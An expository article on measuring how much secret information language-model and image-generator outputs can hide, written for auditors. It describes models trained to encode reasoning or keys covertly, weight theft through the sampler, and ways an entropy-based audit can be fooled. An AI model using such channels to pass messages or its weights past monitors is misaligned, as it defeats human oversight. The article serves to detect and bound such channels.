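# Estimating the Hidden Channel Capacity of Generative Model Outputs

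## What a hidden channel is and how information is measured

A hidden channel is a way for an output to carry information that its task does not need and an ordinary reader does not notice. Generative models, which produce text, images or other data from learned probabilities, have many opportunities to create one because many different outputs can satisfy the same request. The choice among acceptable summaries of an article, for example, can depend on something besides the request. Estimating the channel's capacity means estimating how many bits of information that choice can carry. The hidden information is called the secret and written S, while the prompt is X and the output is Y. The sender is whatever puts the secret into the output, the receiver is whatever extracts it, and the auditor is whoever measures the channel. Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something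 that looks ordinary, is usually deliberate, but neural networks can hide information without anyone intending it.

One of the clearest examples of a hidden channel is one that nobody designed. CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, learned to turn pictures of one kind into pictures of another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Training had two goals. A translated picture had to pass for a genuine map, and a photograph turned into a map and back had to return almost unchanged. An ordinary map cannot meet the second goal, because the same map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Yet the rebuilt photographs closely matched the originals. In one, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed that roof as solid grey, but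 the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places.

The map contained the detail as a faint pattern. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, regions that had looked blank showed variation throughout. They then added noise to the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it, but noise that varied smoothly across the picture did little harm. Most of the information was therefore in fine, low-amplitude detail that people do not see. These tests locate the channel but do not measure it in bits.

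Other undesigned channels have turned up since CycleGAN. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" language model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences sometimes picked up the obsession, though the sequences contained no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the smaller, openly available Qwen2.5-7B. How general the effect is remains in dispute, as the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

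### The prisoners and the confined program

Hidden channels are usually explained through the prisoners' problem from cryptography, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can exchange messages only through a warden, who suspects an escape plan and passes on only what he can fully read. The prisoners accept, and look for a way to communicate inside messages that seem innocent. Simmons's solution already measured the hidden message in bits, and he later summarized it in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a message travels with r extra bits that prove it genuine, the prisoners can use l of those bits for a hidden message. The open message does not change, but only r − l bits are left to guard against forgery. With 20 authentication bits and 8 diverted, 12 remain. The warden notices nothing wrong. In what follows,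 the auditor takes the warden's place.

A decade earlier, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) had approached hidden channels from computer security. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can vary its load on the machine and another program can detect the signal in the system's performance. Lampson called such paths covert channels, meaning channels not intended for information transfer. He also considered the bill sent to the program's owner for the service. The program could encode data in the bill, and he estimated that a restricted format would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". He classed the bill as a legitimate channel, and the text of a language model is closer to the bill than to the machine load, since both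 are meant to carry information and can have extra data hidden in them. For either kind of channel, Lampson noted that closing it completely can be expensive, and that a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to bound its capacity.

### Bits, by way of a coin

To bound a capacity one needs a unit, and Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* supplied it in 1948. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits: the less likely it was, the more one learns from it. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes,

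H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

and it gives the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since most tosses come as no surprise, and a two-headed coin has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a copyist records the result, S, as Y, making a random error one time in ten. This is a binary symmetric channel, which MacKay introduces in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* with the example of a disk drive that sometimes flips a bit. How much does Y reveal about S?

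The information a record conveys about a fair coin toss is the 1 bit of uncertainty before reading it, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 90% of the records are right, someone who reads "heads" can be 90% sure that the toss was heads, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The record therefore conveys about 0.53 bits. Shannon explained why the answer is not 0.9 bits. A copyist who guessed without seeing the coin would be right half the time, so counting correct records would credit him with half a bit for conveying nothing. Even rare errors remove more information than their frequency suggests. In Shannon's own example, a line that sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong delivers 919 bits a second, not 990.

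This difference is the mutual information between S and Y, and one can write it from either end:

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S).

The bar means "given", so H(S|Y) is the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the output is known. The second form is important for auditing because H(Y|S) cannot be negative, which means an output can never reveal more bits about any secret than the output's own entropy.

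Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the copyist is as careless as before, each record conveys only 0.21 bits, because there is less to convey. Capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel allows over all ways of using it, so it does not depend on any particular use. For the careless copyist, it is 0.53 bits, which the fair coin achieves. Shannon proved that, with suitable coding over long enough messages, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, and that no coding can do so above capacity. This is why Lampson could warn that even a tiny effect on a machine's performance will carry a message reliably, if slowly.

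A hidden channel must also avoid detection. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) counts a transmission as successful only if the receiver decodes it correctly and the detector does not flag it. Hidden capacity therefore depends on both the channel and the detector, so a better detector lowers the capacity even when the model stays the same.

Two further measures deal with the fact that an auditor seldom knows the true probabilities and has to work with a model of them. Take only those tosses that came up heads. The copyist's records then say "heads" 90% of the time, but a reader who has not seen the coin must treat both records as equally likely, and a code built on that belief spends 1 bit on each. This is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed when outcomes follow one distribution, p, and the code assumes another, q:

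H(p,q) = Σ p log₂(1/q).

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a reader who knows those odds needs an average of 0.47 bits per toss (the entropy), while a reader who assumes the coin is fair needs 1 bit (the cross-entropy). The difference, 0.53 bits, is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) of the true distribution p from the assumed distribution q. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative, so cross-entropy never falls below entropy. An auditor can therefore score outputs with a reference model, a trusted model without access to the secret, and any error on average will be an overestimate of the entropy, which is the cautious direction. Swapping p and q changes the result. If a fair coin is coded as if it landed heads nine times in ten, the excess is 0.74 bits.

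The value 0.53 appears again because mutual information is exactly the average KL divergence between the output's probability distribution for someone who knows the secret and its distribution for someone who does not. KL divergence is also used in definitions of security that limit how far the distribution of message-bearing outputs may depart from that of ordinary ones.

### Where a language model has room

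A language model estimates how a text is likely to continue. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary that typically has 100,000 entries, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025). Given the prompt, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming first. The software around the model then draws one at random according to those probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. It appends the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its entropy is the sum of the average entropies at each step.

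If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, each would carry 16.6 bits. Real text carries much less. Shannon, who also treated text as a series of random choices, estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what people write. Models trained to be helpful assistants are even more predictable. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of choices per token, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. On science and mathematics exam questions, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had 1.28 effective choices, or about 0.36 bits per token. In story writing, tuning another model to be an assistant reduced its effective choices from 4.05 (2.0 bits) to 2.17 (1.1 bits).

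Small amounts of information per token add up over a whole text. At 0.36 bits per token, 500 tokens total about 180 bits, and at 1.1 bits per token they total about 560. Even the lower figure corresponds to 2¹⁸⁰ equally likely texts, far more than anyone could list.

Normally chance picks among them. A secret could do the picking instead, and if it did so with the same frequencies as chance, the text would look no different. This is feasible: *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) gives a purpose-built scheme whose guaranteed rate approaches the average entropy per token. Much cruder arrangements work too. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions along with a user's biography, from which the model could infer the user's politics only by first working out the year of an election.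 They trained the model to open its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, one for each possible year. The sentences read like filler, but with them the model matched its answers to the user's politics more often than a model that answered directly. Opening sentences picked at random gave no such advantage, so it was the information that helped and not the extra words. (In two of six training runs the model failed to learn the trick.)

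### Three numbers an audit can report

An auditor who announces that a model's outputs can hide so many bits may mean any of three things.

An upper bound is a number of bits that the hidden channel cannot exceed under stated assumptions. The simplest upper bound is the entropy of the output. It holds for every sender and receiver, including ones nobody has thought of, but it counts every free choice in the text, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

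Demonstrated capacity is the amount of hidden information that a test has shown a channel can carry. The auditor has a sender hide known messages, measures how much of them a receiver recovers, and reports the result as a lower bound on capacity. The bound depends on the skill of that sender and receiver, so a better pair may raise it.

Usable information is how much a signal improves the predictions or decisions of a given class of readers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that encrypting a text may preserve its Shannon information about some question while making the text nearly useless to any reader with limited computing power. If the readers' task is to answer questions, the paper's measure is in percentage points of accuracy rather than bits.

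These numbers can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even though each is a legitimate answer to the question of how much a text can hide. A kilobyte of English is roughly 250 tokens. An auditor who knew only the size of the vocabulary could guarantee only that it hides no more than 4,150 bits. With the entropies that Yang and colleagues measured, that bound drops to between 90 and 280 bits. Roger and Greenblatt had a second model paraphrase each text before the receiver saw it, and found that under the right conditions the best hiding schemes they could build conveyed at most 3 bits per kilobyte. The ratio between these figures is only indicative, because they come from different models and different kinds of text, and the paraphrasing itself removed hidden information.

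Usable information can differ from the other two measures in two ways that matter to an auditor. It can be zero for a monitor without the key, even when the channel carries hundreds of bits to a receiver who has it. A very small channel can also be enough for a task. The 18 opening sentences could convey at most 4.2 bits, but the decision they served, whether to give the liberal or the conservative answer, needed only one bit.

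## Deciding what to measure: the secret, the receiver and what the task needs

The hidden capacity of a text depends on which secret the auditor has in mind, who reads the text, what that reader already knows and how many texts the reader collects. It also depends on the task, because information counts as hidden only if the task did not call for it. Two auditors who settle these points differently can report very different figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

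### Which secret

An output cannot reveal more bits about a secret than the secret contains, so the size of the secret limits how much leakage can be measured. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes language models trained to leak a 32-bit key that appears in their prompt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a much larger secret, the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), which a thief who controls the server could hide in ordinary answers. The weights of a one-terabyte model amount to 8 trillion bits. In subliminal learning, the secret is a trait of the teacher model. If the trait is a fondness for one of 16 animals, it amounts to at most 4 bits, spread over a whole training set. A channel that carries 32 bits per answer could leak the key in one answer, but would need 250 billion answers to leak the weights.

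Mutual information is an average over possible secrets, so the auditor must also specify how likely each one is. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), who measured leaks from conventional computer programs in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, recommend probabilities that reflect what the attacker believes. Their example is a login program that reveals only whether a guess at an eight-character password was right. The program stays the same, but the amount an attacker learns from one guess depends on these probabilities. An attacker who knows that the password is one of eight colour words learns just over 0.54 bits. An attacker who knows only that people favour dictionary words learns about 0.006 bits, and if a machine assigned the passwords at random, the figure is below 10⁻¹⁵ bits.

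Auditors of hidden channels often use random bits as the secret. Rinberg and colleagues do so because model weights barely compress, which makes them look like random bits. Random bits suit a sender that can encode its message as it likes, but using them can badly understate the leak from a program that leaks by accident, like the login check.

### What the receiver knows

Suppose a program takes a secret bit and a random key bit and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To a reader without the key, both outputs are equally likely whatever the secret is, so the output carries 0 bits about the secret. A reader with the key can work out the secret exactly and gets 1 bit. Clark and colleagues use this example to argue that a leak cannot be measured without specifying what the observer already knows. They therefore measure the information the output gives about the secret beyond that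 prior knowledge.

The receiver of a language model's output may already know the prompt, so the basic quantity for an audit is I(S;Y|X), the mutual information between the secret S and the output Y given the prompt X. If the secret is independent of the prompt, assuming that the receiver knows the prompt is also the cautious choice, because this knowledge cannot reduce what the receiver learns about the secret from the output. When the secret is part of the prompt, as in *TrojanStego*, X must mean the rest of the prompt. Otherwise the receiver would already know the secret, and I(S;Y|X) would be zero for every channel.

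A receiver without the prompt may still be able to recover the secret from more text, so an auditor who relies on the prompt staying private could miss a working channel. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Steganography Without Modification*, tested a channel that carries 32 bits per response to a receiver with a copy of the model. Given the prompt, the receiver could recover all 32 bits from 300 tokens, with an accuracy of up to 100% depending on the model and the kind of text. Without the prompt, it needed 600 to 800 tokens.

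The capacity also depends on whether the receiver has access to the model. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Silva, Sala and Gabrys (2024) compared a receiver that had no model with one that had a compressed copy of the sender's. They let the sender distort the model's probabilities by increasing amounts and recorded the highest rate at which messages arrived without error. With the copy, the rate rose from 0.25 to 0.75 bits per token. Without it, no messages arrived without error until the permitted distortion was fairly large, after which the rate rose from 0.25 to 0.40.

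When the channel is a by-product of training, it is harder to say what the receiver needs. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a student picks up a teacher's trait most consistently when both derive from the same model, which suggests that the student's weights act as a kind of key. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. An auditor who tests only closely related receivers may therefore miss others that can read the channel. (Receivers also differ in computing power, which mutual information ignores and measures of usable information take into account.)

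### One output or a day's traffic

A capacity figure per output is enough when the secret is a short key. For model weights, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how many days the theft would take. If a server sends out a terabyte a day and a thief could use all of it, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a day. With their checks in place, they estimate that the thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without detection, so the theft would take more than 200 days. They add that a leak lasting months or years may not be worth much, because the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

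Multiplying the leak measured in one output by the number of outputs per day can underestimate or overestimate the daily leak. If one output is the encrypted bit from the example above and another is the key, each alone carries 0 bits about the secret, but together they carry 1 bit. Adding separate measurements would miss this leak. If a model instead sends the same 32-bit key a thousand times, the extra copies help the receiver correct mistakes, as *TrojanStego* notes, but the total never exceeds 32 bits. Adding entropies is safer, because the entropy of several outputs together is never more than the sum of their separate entropies. For the encrypted bit and its key, that sum is 2 bits, a cautious overestimate of the 1 bit leaked.

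### What the task needs

To define hidden capacity, suppose that for every prompt the auditor can say which outputs would be acceptable. A sender is then a rule that gives, for each prompt and each secret, the probability of every output. *The hidden capacity relative to the task is the largest value of I(S;Y|X) over all ways of choosing the secret and all senders that produce only acceptable outputs and that an ordinary reader does not notice.*

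How much the second condition limits the sender depends on the reader. Suppose a prompt has eight acceptable answers. If the reader checks only that the answer is acceptable, the sender can use all eight equally often and convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But suppose the reader also knows how often each answer normally appears, with one appearing 90% of the time and the other seven splitting the rest equally. A sender that has to match those frequencies can convey at most their entropy, 0.75 bits.

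The definition also assumes that the task does not require the output to reveal the secret. If the secret is a confidential report and the task is to summarise it, an honest summary reveals a great deal about the secret, and only the information beyond what the task requires is hidden. If T is the part of the output that the task determines, this excess is I(S;Y|X,T), the information that the output gives about the secret to someone who already knows the prompt and T.

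Nobody can list all the acceptable answers to a realistic prompt, so experiments use a substitute for that list. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-4 compare each of the model's answers with a reference answer, and measured quality by the share of comparisons the model's answers won. They reasoned that training would remove a hiding scheme that made answers noticeably worse. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, instead set numerical limits on how much the sender may change the original's form and how much it may change the meaning. They set similar limits on an attacker who tries to destroy the hidden message. Capacity is then the amount of hidden information the best sender can get past the best attacker.

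### Meaning and wording

For many tasks the obvious candidate for T is the meaning of the output, which leaves the wording free. If M is the meaning, the entropy of the output splits exactly in two:

H(Y|X) = H(M|X) + H(Y|X,M).

The first part is uncertainty about which meaning the model will express, and the second is about how it will word that meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The total entropy is 1.36 bits. The first two answers mean the same, so the meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.89 bits are uncertainty about wording. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (Niu and Zhang, 2024) proves that the entropy of the meanings can never exceed the total for any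 grouping of this kind.

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when a model is unsure of its facts, so they treated wording as a nuisance to remove. They draw several answers to one question, group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. An auditor can use the same method but keep the differences in wording. A smaller language model checks whether the answers imply each other, and its results matched human labels on 92.7% of answers in one set of questions and 95.5% in another. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) represents each answer as a point in space and groups points that lie close together, instead of using that smaller model.

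Separating wording from meaning does not separate the hidden channel from the task, because the choice of meaning can also carry hidden information. If a model is asked to name a planet of the solar system, there are eight right answers, each with a different meaning, and a sender that picks among them conveys 3 bits. The wording part is zero, so an auditor who measured only wording would report no channel. Roger and Greenblatt ran into this problem with paraphrasing, which changes wording and keeps meaning. If a model illustrates an abstract idea with an example, a weaker paraphrasing model may be unable to come up with a different one, and the information in that choice survives. A large prime number in a cryptographic program is harder still, since the paraphraser may identify the number as suspicious but be unable to replace it. In the model that Huo and Xiang analyse, meaning carries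 the entire hidden message. A fixed random rule picks the wording, which the receiver ignores.

Sometimes, however, the task depends on the exact wording. A paraphrase of a poem would not satisfy someone who asked for the poem. Roger and Greenblatt observe that it can take a deep understanding of a whole program to know whether two of its steps could be swapped without harm, and so whether their order is a free choice.

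A high entropy of meaning does not show that the task allowed a choice, because the question may have been ambiguous or the model may not have known the answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that estimates based on answers can mix up these causes, and proposes grouping the possible readings of the question instead. Separating the entropy of meaning from the rest still helps show where there is room to hide information, but an auditor who needs an upper bound should use the total entropy. An auditor who subtracts any entropy as "needed by the task" needs an argument that the task determined it.

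### Eight openings

Even the total entropy says only how much room there is. Whether anything uses that room depends on what does the choosing. For any one prompt, the formula for mutual information is the same as before, H(Y) − H(Y|S). Averaging it over prompts gives the identity on which most of the later methods rest:

I(S;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,S).

The first term measures how much the output varies for someone who knows the prompt but not the secret. The second measures the variation that remains when they also know the secret, which counts as channel noise.

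Suppose a model has eight equally good ways to open an answer and uses each of them one-eighth of the time. A 3-bit secret, with all eight values equally likely, may or may not influence which opening the model uses.

| What picks the opening | Entropy without the secret | Entropy with the secret | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The secret half the time, otherwise chance | 3 bits | 2.22 bits | 0.78 bits |
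| The secret | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The same eight openings appear equally often in every row, so no test on the text alone can tell the rows apart. The auditor has to know the secret, or change it and see how the outputs respond. (The middle row carries less than half of 3 bits because the receiver cannot tell which openings were picked at random.) The 18 stock sentences that Roger and Greenblatt taught to GPT-3.5-Turbo are a real example of the last row, and their control with randomly picked sentences is an example of the first.

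The identity also exposes an easy mistake. An auditor with access to a model's probabilities might run the model as it normally runs, with the secret in its context, and add up the entropy at each token. That sum is H(Y|X,S), the noise. The harmless model in the first row would score 3 bits. The model in the last row, which puts all its probability on the one opening that stands for the secret, would score 0. *A model that encodes its secret deterministically would look like the safest of all.*

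The remedy is to average the probabilities over the possible secrets before computing the entropy. In the last row, each of the eight secrets makes a different opening certain, so each opening has an average probability of one in eight and the entropy is 3 bits, the correct value. Realistic secrets have far too many possible values to average over, so auditors score the outputs with a reference model instead.

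Clark and colleagues made the same point about conventional programs. A program that sets its output by tossing a coin has 1 bit of output entropy but leaks nothing. If a program uses no randomness, the second term is zero, and all the variation that remains for someone who knows the other inputs is information about the secret. A language model comes close to this case when its software always takes the most likely token, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that rounding differences in the hardware can change the output even when every setting is the same.

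### The sampler or the model as sender

The sampler is the software that uses random numbers to draw tokens from a model's probabilities. Either the sampler or the model can be the sender, and which measurements are valid depends on which one it is.

If the sampler is the sender, the model's probabilities are what they would have been anyway, and the secret replaces chance in the draw. Rinberg and colleagues study this case, with a thief who controls the server. The sender doesn't have to alter the software. Mächtle and colleagues sent their 32 bits without changing the weights, the sampling code or the output probabilities. In this case, the entropy of the model's probabilities is a proper upper bound as long as the outputs follow those probabilities, because the secret doesn't affect the probabilities themselves. The auditor can also record the random numbers that the sampler was supposed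 to use, run the model again and compare the results, which will reveal whether the sampler chose differently.

If the model is the sender, its probabilities depend on the secret, and the sampler can draw from them correctly. The models in *TrojanStego* work this way. With keys of 8 to 32 bits, one version of Meta's Llama 8B transmitted 99.4% to 99.9% of the bits correctly. For keys of 40 to 64 bits, this fell to 80.4% to 88.5%, though the model had trained only on 32-bit keys. A check that reruns such a model would pass, because the model would produce the same text with the same key hidden in it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore exclude the case in which a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

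The table shows how the methods in the following sections apply to each sender. The last method measures the steganographic gap, which is the usable information a suspected receiver gets from a text minus what a comparable outsider gets.

| Method | Sampler as sender | Model as sender |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's own probabilities | Upper bound, if outputs follow those probabilities | Not valid with the secret in the context |
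| Scoring outputs with a reference model | Upper bound on average | Upper bound on average, if the reference model has no access to the secret |
| Limits set by a detector | Upper bound, with the honest model as the standard | Needs a trusted sample of ordinary outputs |
| Re-running the model | Upper bound | No bound |
| Planted messages | Lower bound, if the auditor can give the sampler a message | Lower bound, if the auditor can give the model a message |
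| Counting and neural estimates | Usable when the auditor knows the secrets | Usable when the auditor knows the secrets |
| Steganographic gap | Usable if the hidden information helps with a task | Usable if the hidden information helps with a task |

The trusted sample is hard to obtain when the output is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect ordinary reasoning, the auditor would first have to filter out any reasoning with hidden content, which the auditor cannot yet do. Reasoning also varies so much between models that a sample from one may not show what is ordinary for another.

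## An upper bound from the entropy of the outputs

The output's entropy, H(Y|X), is an upper bound on what the output can reveal about any secret. Nobody knows this entropy exactly, because it depends on the probability of every possible output, averaged over all secrets. But an auditor can have a reference model compute a probability, q(Y|X), for each output that actually occurred. The output's surprisal is log₂ 1/q(Y|X), the number of bits it costs under the reference. The average surprisal is a cross-entropy, which is never below the entropy, so

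I(S;Y|X) ≤ H(Y|X) ≤ average of log₂ 1/q(Y|X).

This holds provided that the reference has no access to the secret. The average surprisal equals the mutual information plus H(Y|X,S), the variation unrelated to the secret, plus the KL divergence of the true distribution from the reference. In the earlier example where the secret picked one of eight openings half the time, only 0.78 of the 3 bits of entropy were information. A reference that treats all eight openings as equally likely gives an average surprisal of 3 bits. A worse reference, which gives one opening a probability of one-half and splits the rest equally among the other seven, gives 3.46 bits, so the bound is 0.46 bits looser but still valid.

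Data compression also shows why the bound holds. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a language model's probabilities to turn a text into a file about as long as the text's surprisal. *Information Capacity* (2025), which ranks language models by how well they compress text, puts the overhead at rounding up, one extra bit and a small allowance for numerical precision. Anyone with the same model can decompress the file and recover the text, including anything hidden in it, so the text cannot hold more information than the file. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, connect this to limits on how much data may leave a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes can leave, nobody can steal more than that. Text compresses far better than model weights, so compressing the outputs first allows a stricter limit. An auditor who only wants the bound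 can add up the surprisals without compressing anything. This also avoids decompression, which can fail if two copies of the model compute even slightly different probabilities.

### From outputs to a daily figure

The procedure has six steps.

1. Collect outputs under the conditions of real use, with secrets that vary as they would there. New prompts help more than repeated answers to old ones. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, show that with P prompts and M answers to each, the sampling error shrinks in line with √(1/P + 1/(PM)). By that formula, even unlimited answers per prompt reduce the error by less than 30% compared with one answer per prompt.

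2. Choose a reference model that has no access to the secret, and settle the choice before looking at the outputs.

3. Score each output. The reference processes the prompt and then the output from left to right, and the auditor records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The marker that ends the text needs a score too, because the length of an answer can also carry information.

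4. Average the totals for whole outputs. Multiplying an average rate per token by an average length can give too low a figure if longer outputs also have more entropy per token. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in coding answers from the assistant version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, where the correlation between length and entropy per token was 0.61.

5. Attach a confidence interval and report its upper end. Suppose 400 answers to different prompts average 160 bits, with a standard deviation of 100. The standard error is then 5 bits, and the upper 95% limit is about 168. With several answers per prompt, the auditor should resample whole prompts, since answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence.

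6. Multiply by volume. At 168 bits each, a million answers a day can carry at most 168 million bits, or 21 megabytes. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 130 years.

Because the reference supplies the probabilities, the auditor only has to estimate an average, so this bound is not subject to the sample-size limit on methods that estimate mutual information from samples alone. But rare, very surprising outputs can dominate that average. If one answer in a thousand contains a long random string that scores 100,000 bits, those answers alone add 100 bits to the true average. A sample of 400 answers will miss them about two times in three, and the auditor will then report 168 bits when the true average is about 260. The usual confidence interval won't reveal the error, because it reflects only the variation in the sample. Yang and colleagues similarly caution against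 averaging the surprisals of sampled tokens, because small samples miss the long tail of unlikely tokens and tend to underestimate the entropy.

One remedy is to mix a uniform distribution into the reference. If the language model gets 99% of the weight and a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens gets 1%, no token can score more than 23.3 bits, and no token's score rises by more than 0.015 bits. An output of limited length then has a known maximum score, so the auditor can calculate a confidence interval without assuming anything about the tail. However, this requires a larger sample. For outputs of up to 500 tokens, a standard Hoeffding interval still adds about 140 bits to the average after 10,000 outputs.

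A stricter remedy is to withhold every output whose surprisal exceeds a threshold. The reference's probabilities sum to 1, so for any prompt at most 2²⁰⁰ outputs can have a surprisal of 200 bits or less. An output that passes a 200-bit threshold can therefore carry at most 200 bits, whatever the sender does. This limit holds even if the sender changes its behaviour after the audit, unlike a limit based on an average over past outputs.

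The prompts matter for the same reason. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and found that the model's effective number of choices jumped before falling again. In a simulated task, unexpected feedback that disrupted the model's plan also raised it. An average measured on ordinary prompts therefore does not bound the capacity available to someone who can write prompts that make the outputs less predictable.

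### Choosing the reference

A better predictor gives a tighter bound on the same text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured this on a large collection of chatbot conversations, using Mistral-7B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Treating every token as equally likely takes 15 bits per token. The general-purpose compressor gzip, applied to the tokens, reduced this to 77%, while Mistral-7B reduced it to 18%, or 2.7 bits per token. They then trained small add-ons for the model, each on conversations about one topic. The add-on for the right topic lowered the figure to 9%, or about 1.35 bits per token, and even add-ons for the wrong topic lowered it to 13%. For a 500-token answer, the right add-on would lower the bound from about 1,350 bits to 675, although the text and anything hidden in it would be unchanged.

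*Information Capacity* reports that larger models predict tokens more accurately but need more compute. An auditor can therefore get a tighter bound by using a larger reference model, but two auditors' figures are comparable only if they used the same one.

If the auditor trains the reference on the audited model's own outputs, and every output contains the same key, the reference may learn to predict the key. It then contains information about the secret, so its scores fall and the bound no longer holds. Held-out test data do not help, because they contain the same key. The auditor should train the reference on outputs made with other secrets, or on outputs from a trusted model. Choosing the best of several references after seeing the text also invalidates the bound, but with ten references, adding log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per choice restores it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested an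 automatic choice based only on the prompt, which needs no such correction. It reached 10%, nearly as good as the right add-on.

The audited model often predicts its own outputs better than any other model, but whether the auditor can use it as the reference depends on where the secret is. If the secret appears only in the context, the auditor can remove it and score the outputs with the same model. The auditor can also use the model's own probabilities when the sampler is the sender. But if training has put the secret into the weights, changing the context doesn't remove it, and a model that always expresses its secret in the same way would again score 0 bits. An auditor who suspects such a secret needs a different model as the reference, preferably one that was not trained on the audited model's outputs.

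### How much entropy models have

Yang and colleagues found that tuning a model to be an assistant reduces its effective number of next-token choices by a factor of 2 to 5, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of some outputs, the number fell from 12 to 1.2. Twelve choices correspond to 3.58 bits per token and 1.2 choices to 0.26, so a 500-token answer would have about 1,790 bits of entropy before tuning and 132 after if those rates held throughout. The number of choices usually falls as a text goes on, so the 1,790-bit figure in particular is likely to be too high.

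These measurements are estimates of entropy, not safe upper bounds for an auditor to rely on. Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt, mostly from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 2023 and 2024. At each step they kept only the most likely tokens that made up 90% of the probability. For short outputs they computed the entropy of this shortened list at every step, and for long ones they used the surprisal of the tokens drawn. If a real system also discards the other tokens, and the sender cannot change that, the shortened list is the right one to measure. Otherwise, it leaves out part of the channel. In the worst case, the missing 10% of probability is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens and adds about 2.1 bits per token, eight times the 0.26 bits measured. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities, so it cannot bound how much the outputs reveal about a secret held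 in the weights.

Cheng and colleagues measured newer models and added up the entropy of whole answers, including the uncertainty about where they end. They used 100 prompts per task and 100 answers per prompt. For the assistant versions of three open-weight models, the averages in bits per answer were:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58 | 156 | 82 |
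| Coding | 117 | 182 | 23 |
| Sentence completion | 162 | 271 | 740 |
| Story writing | 655 | 680 | 1,287 |

The task matters more than the model here, and a low rate per token does not guarantee a low total. In story writing, tuning reduced the effective choices of Google's Gemma-3-12B from 8.7 to 2.2 per token, but the entropy of a whole story rose by 29%, since the tuned model wrote at greater length. An auditor who relied on the number of choices per token would conclude that tuning had shrunk the channel when the room in each output had grown. (Cheng and colleagues limited sampling to the 100 most likely tokens and stopped answers at 4,000 tokens, so a system without those limits could have more entropy.)

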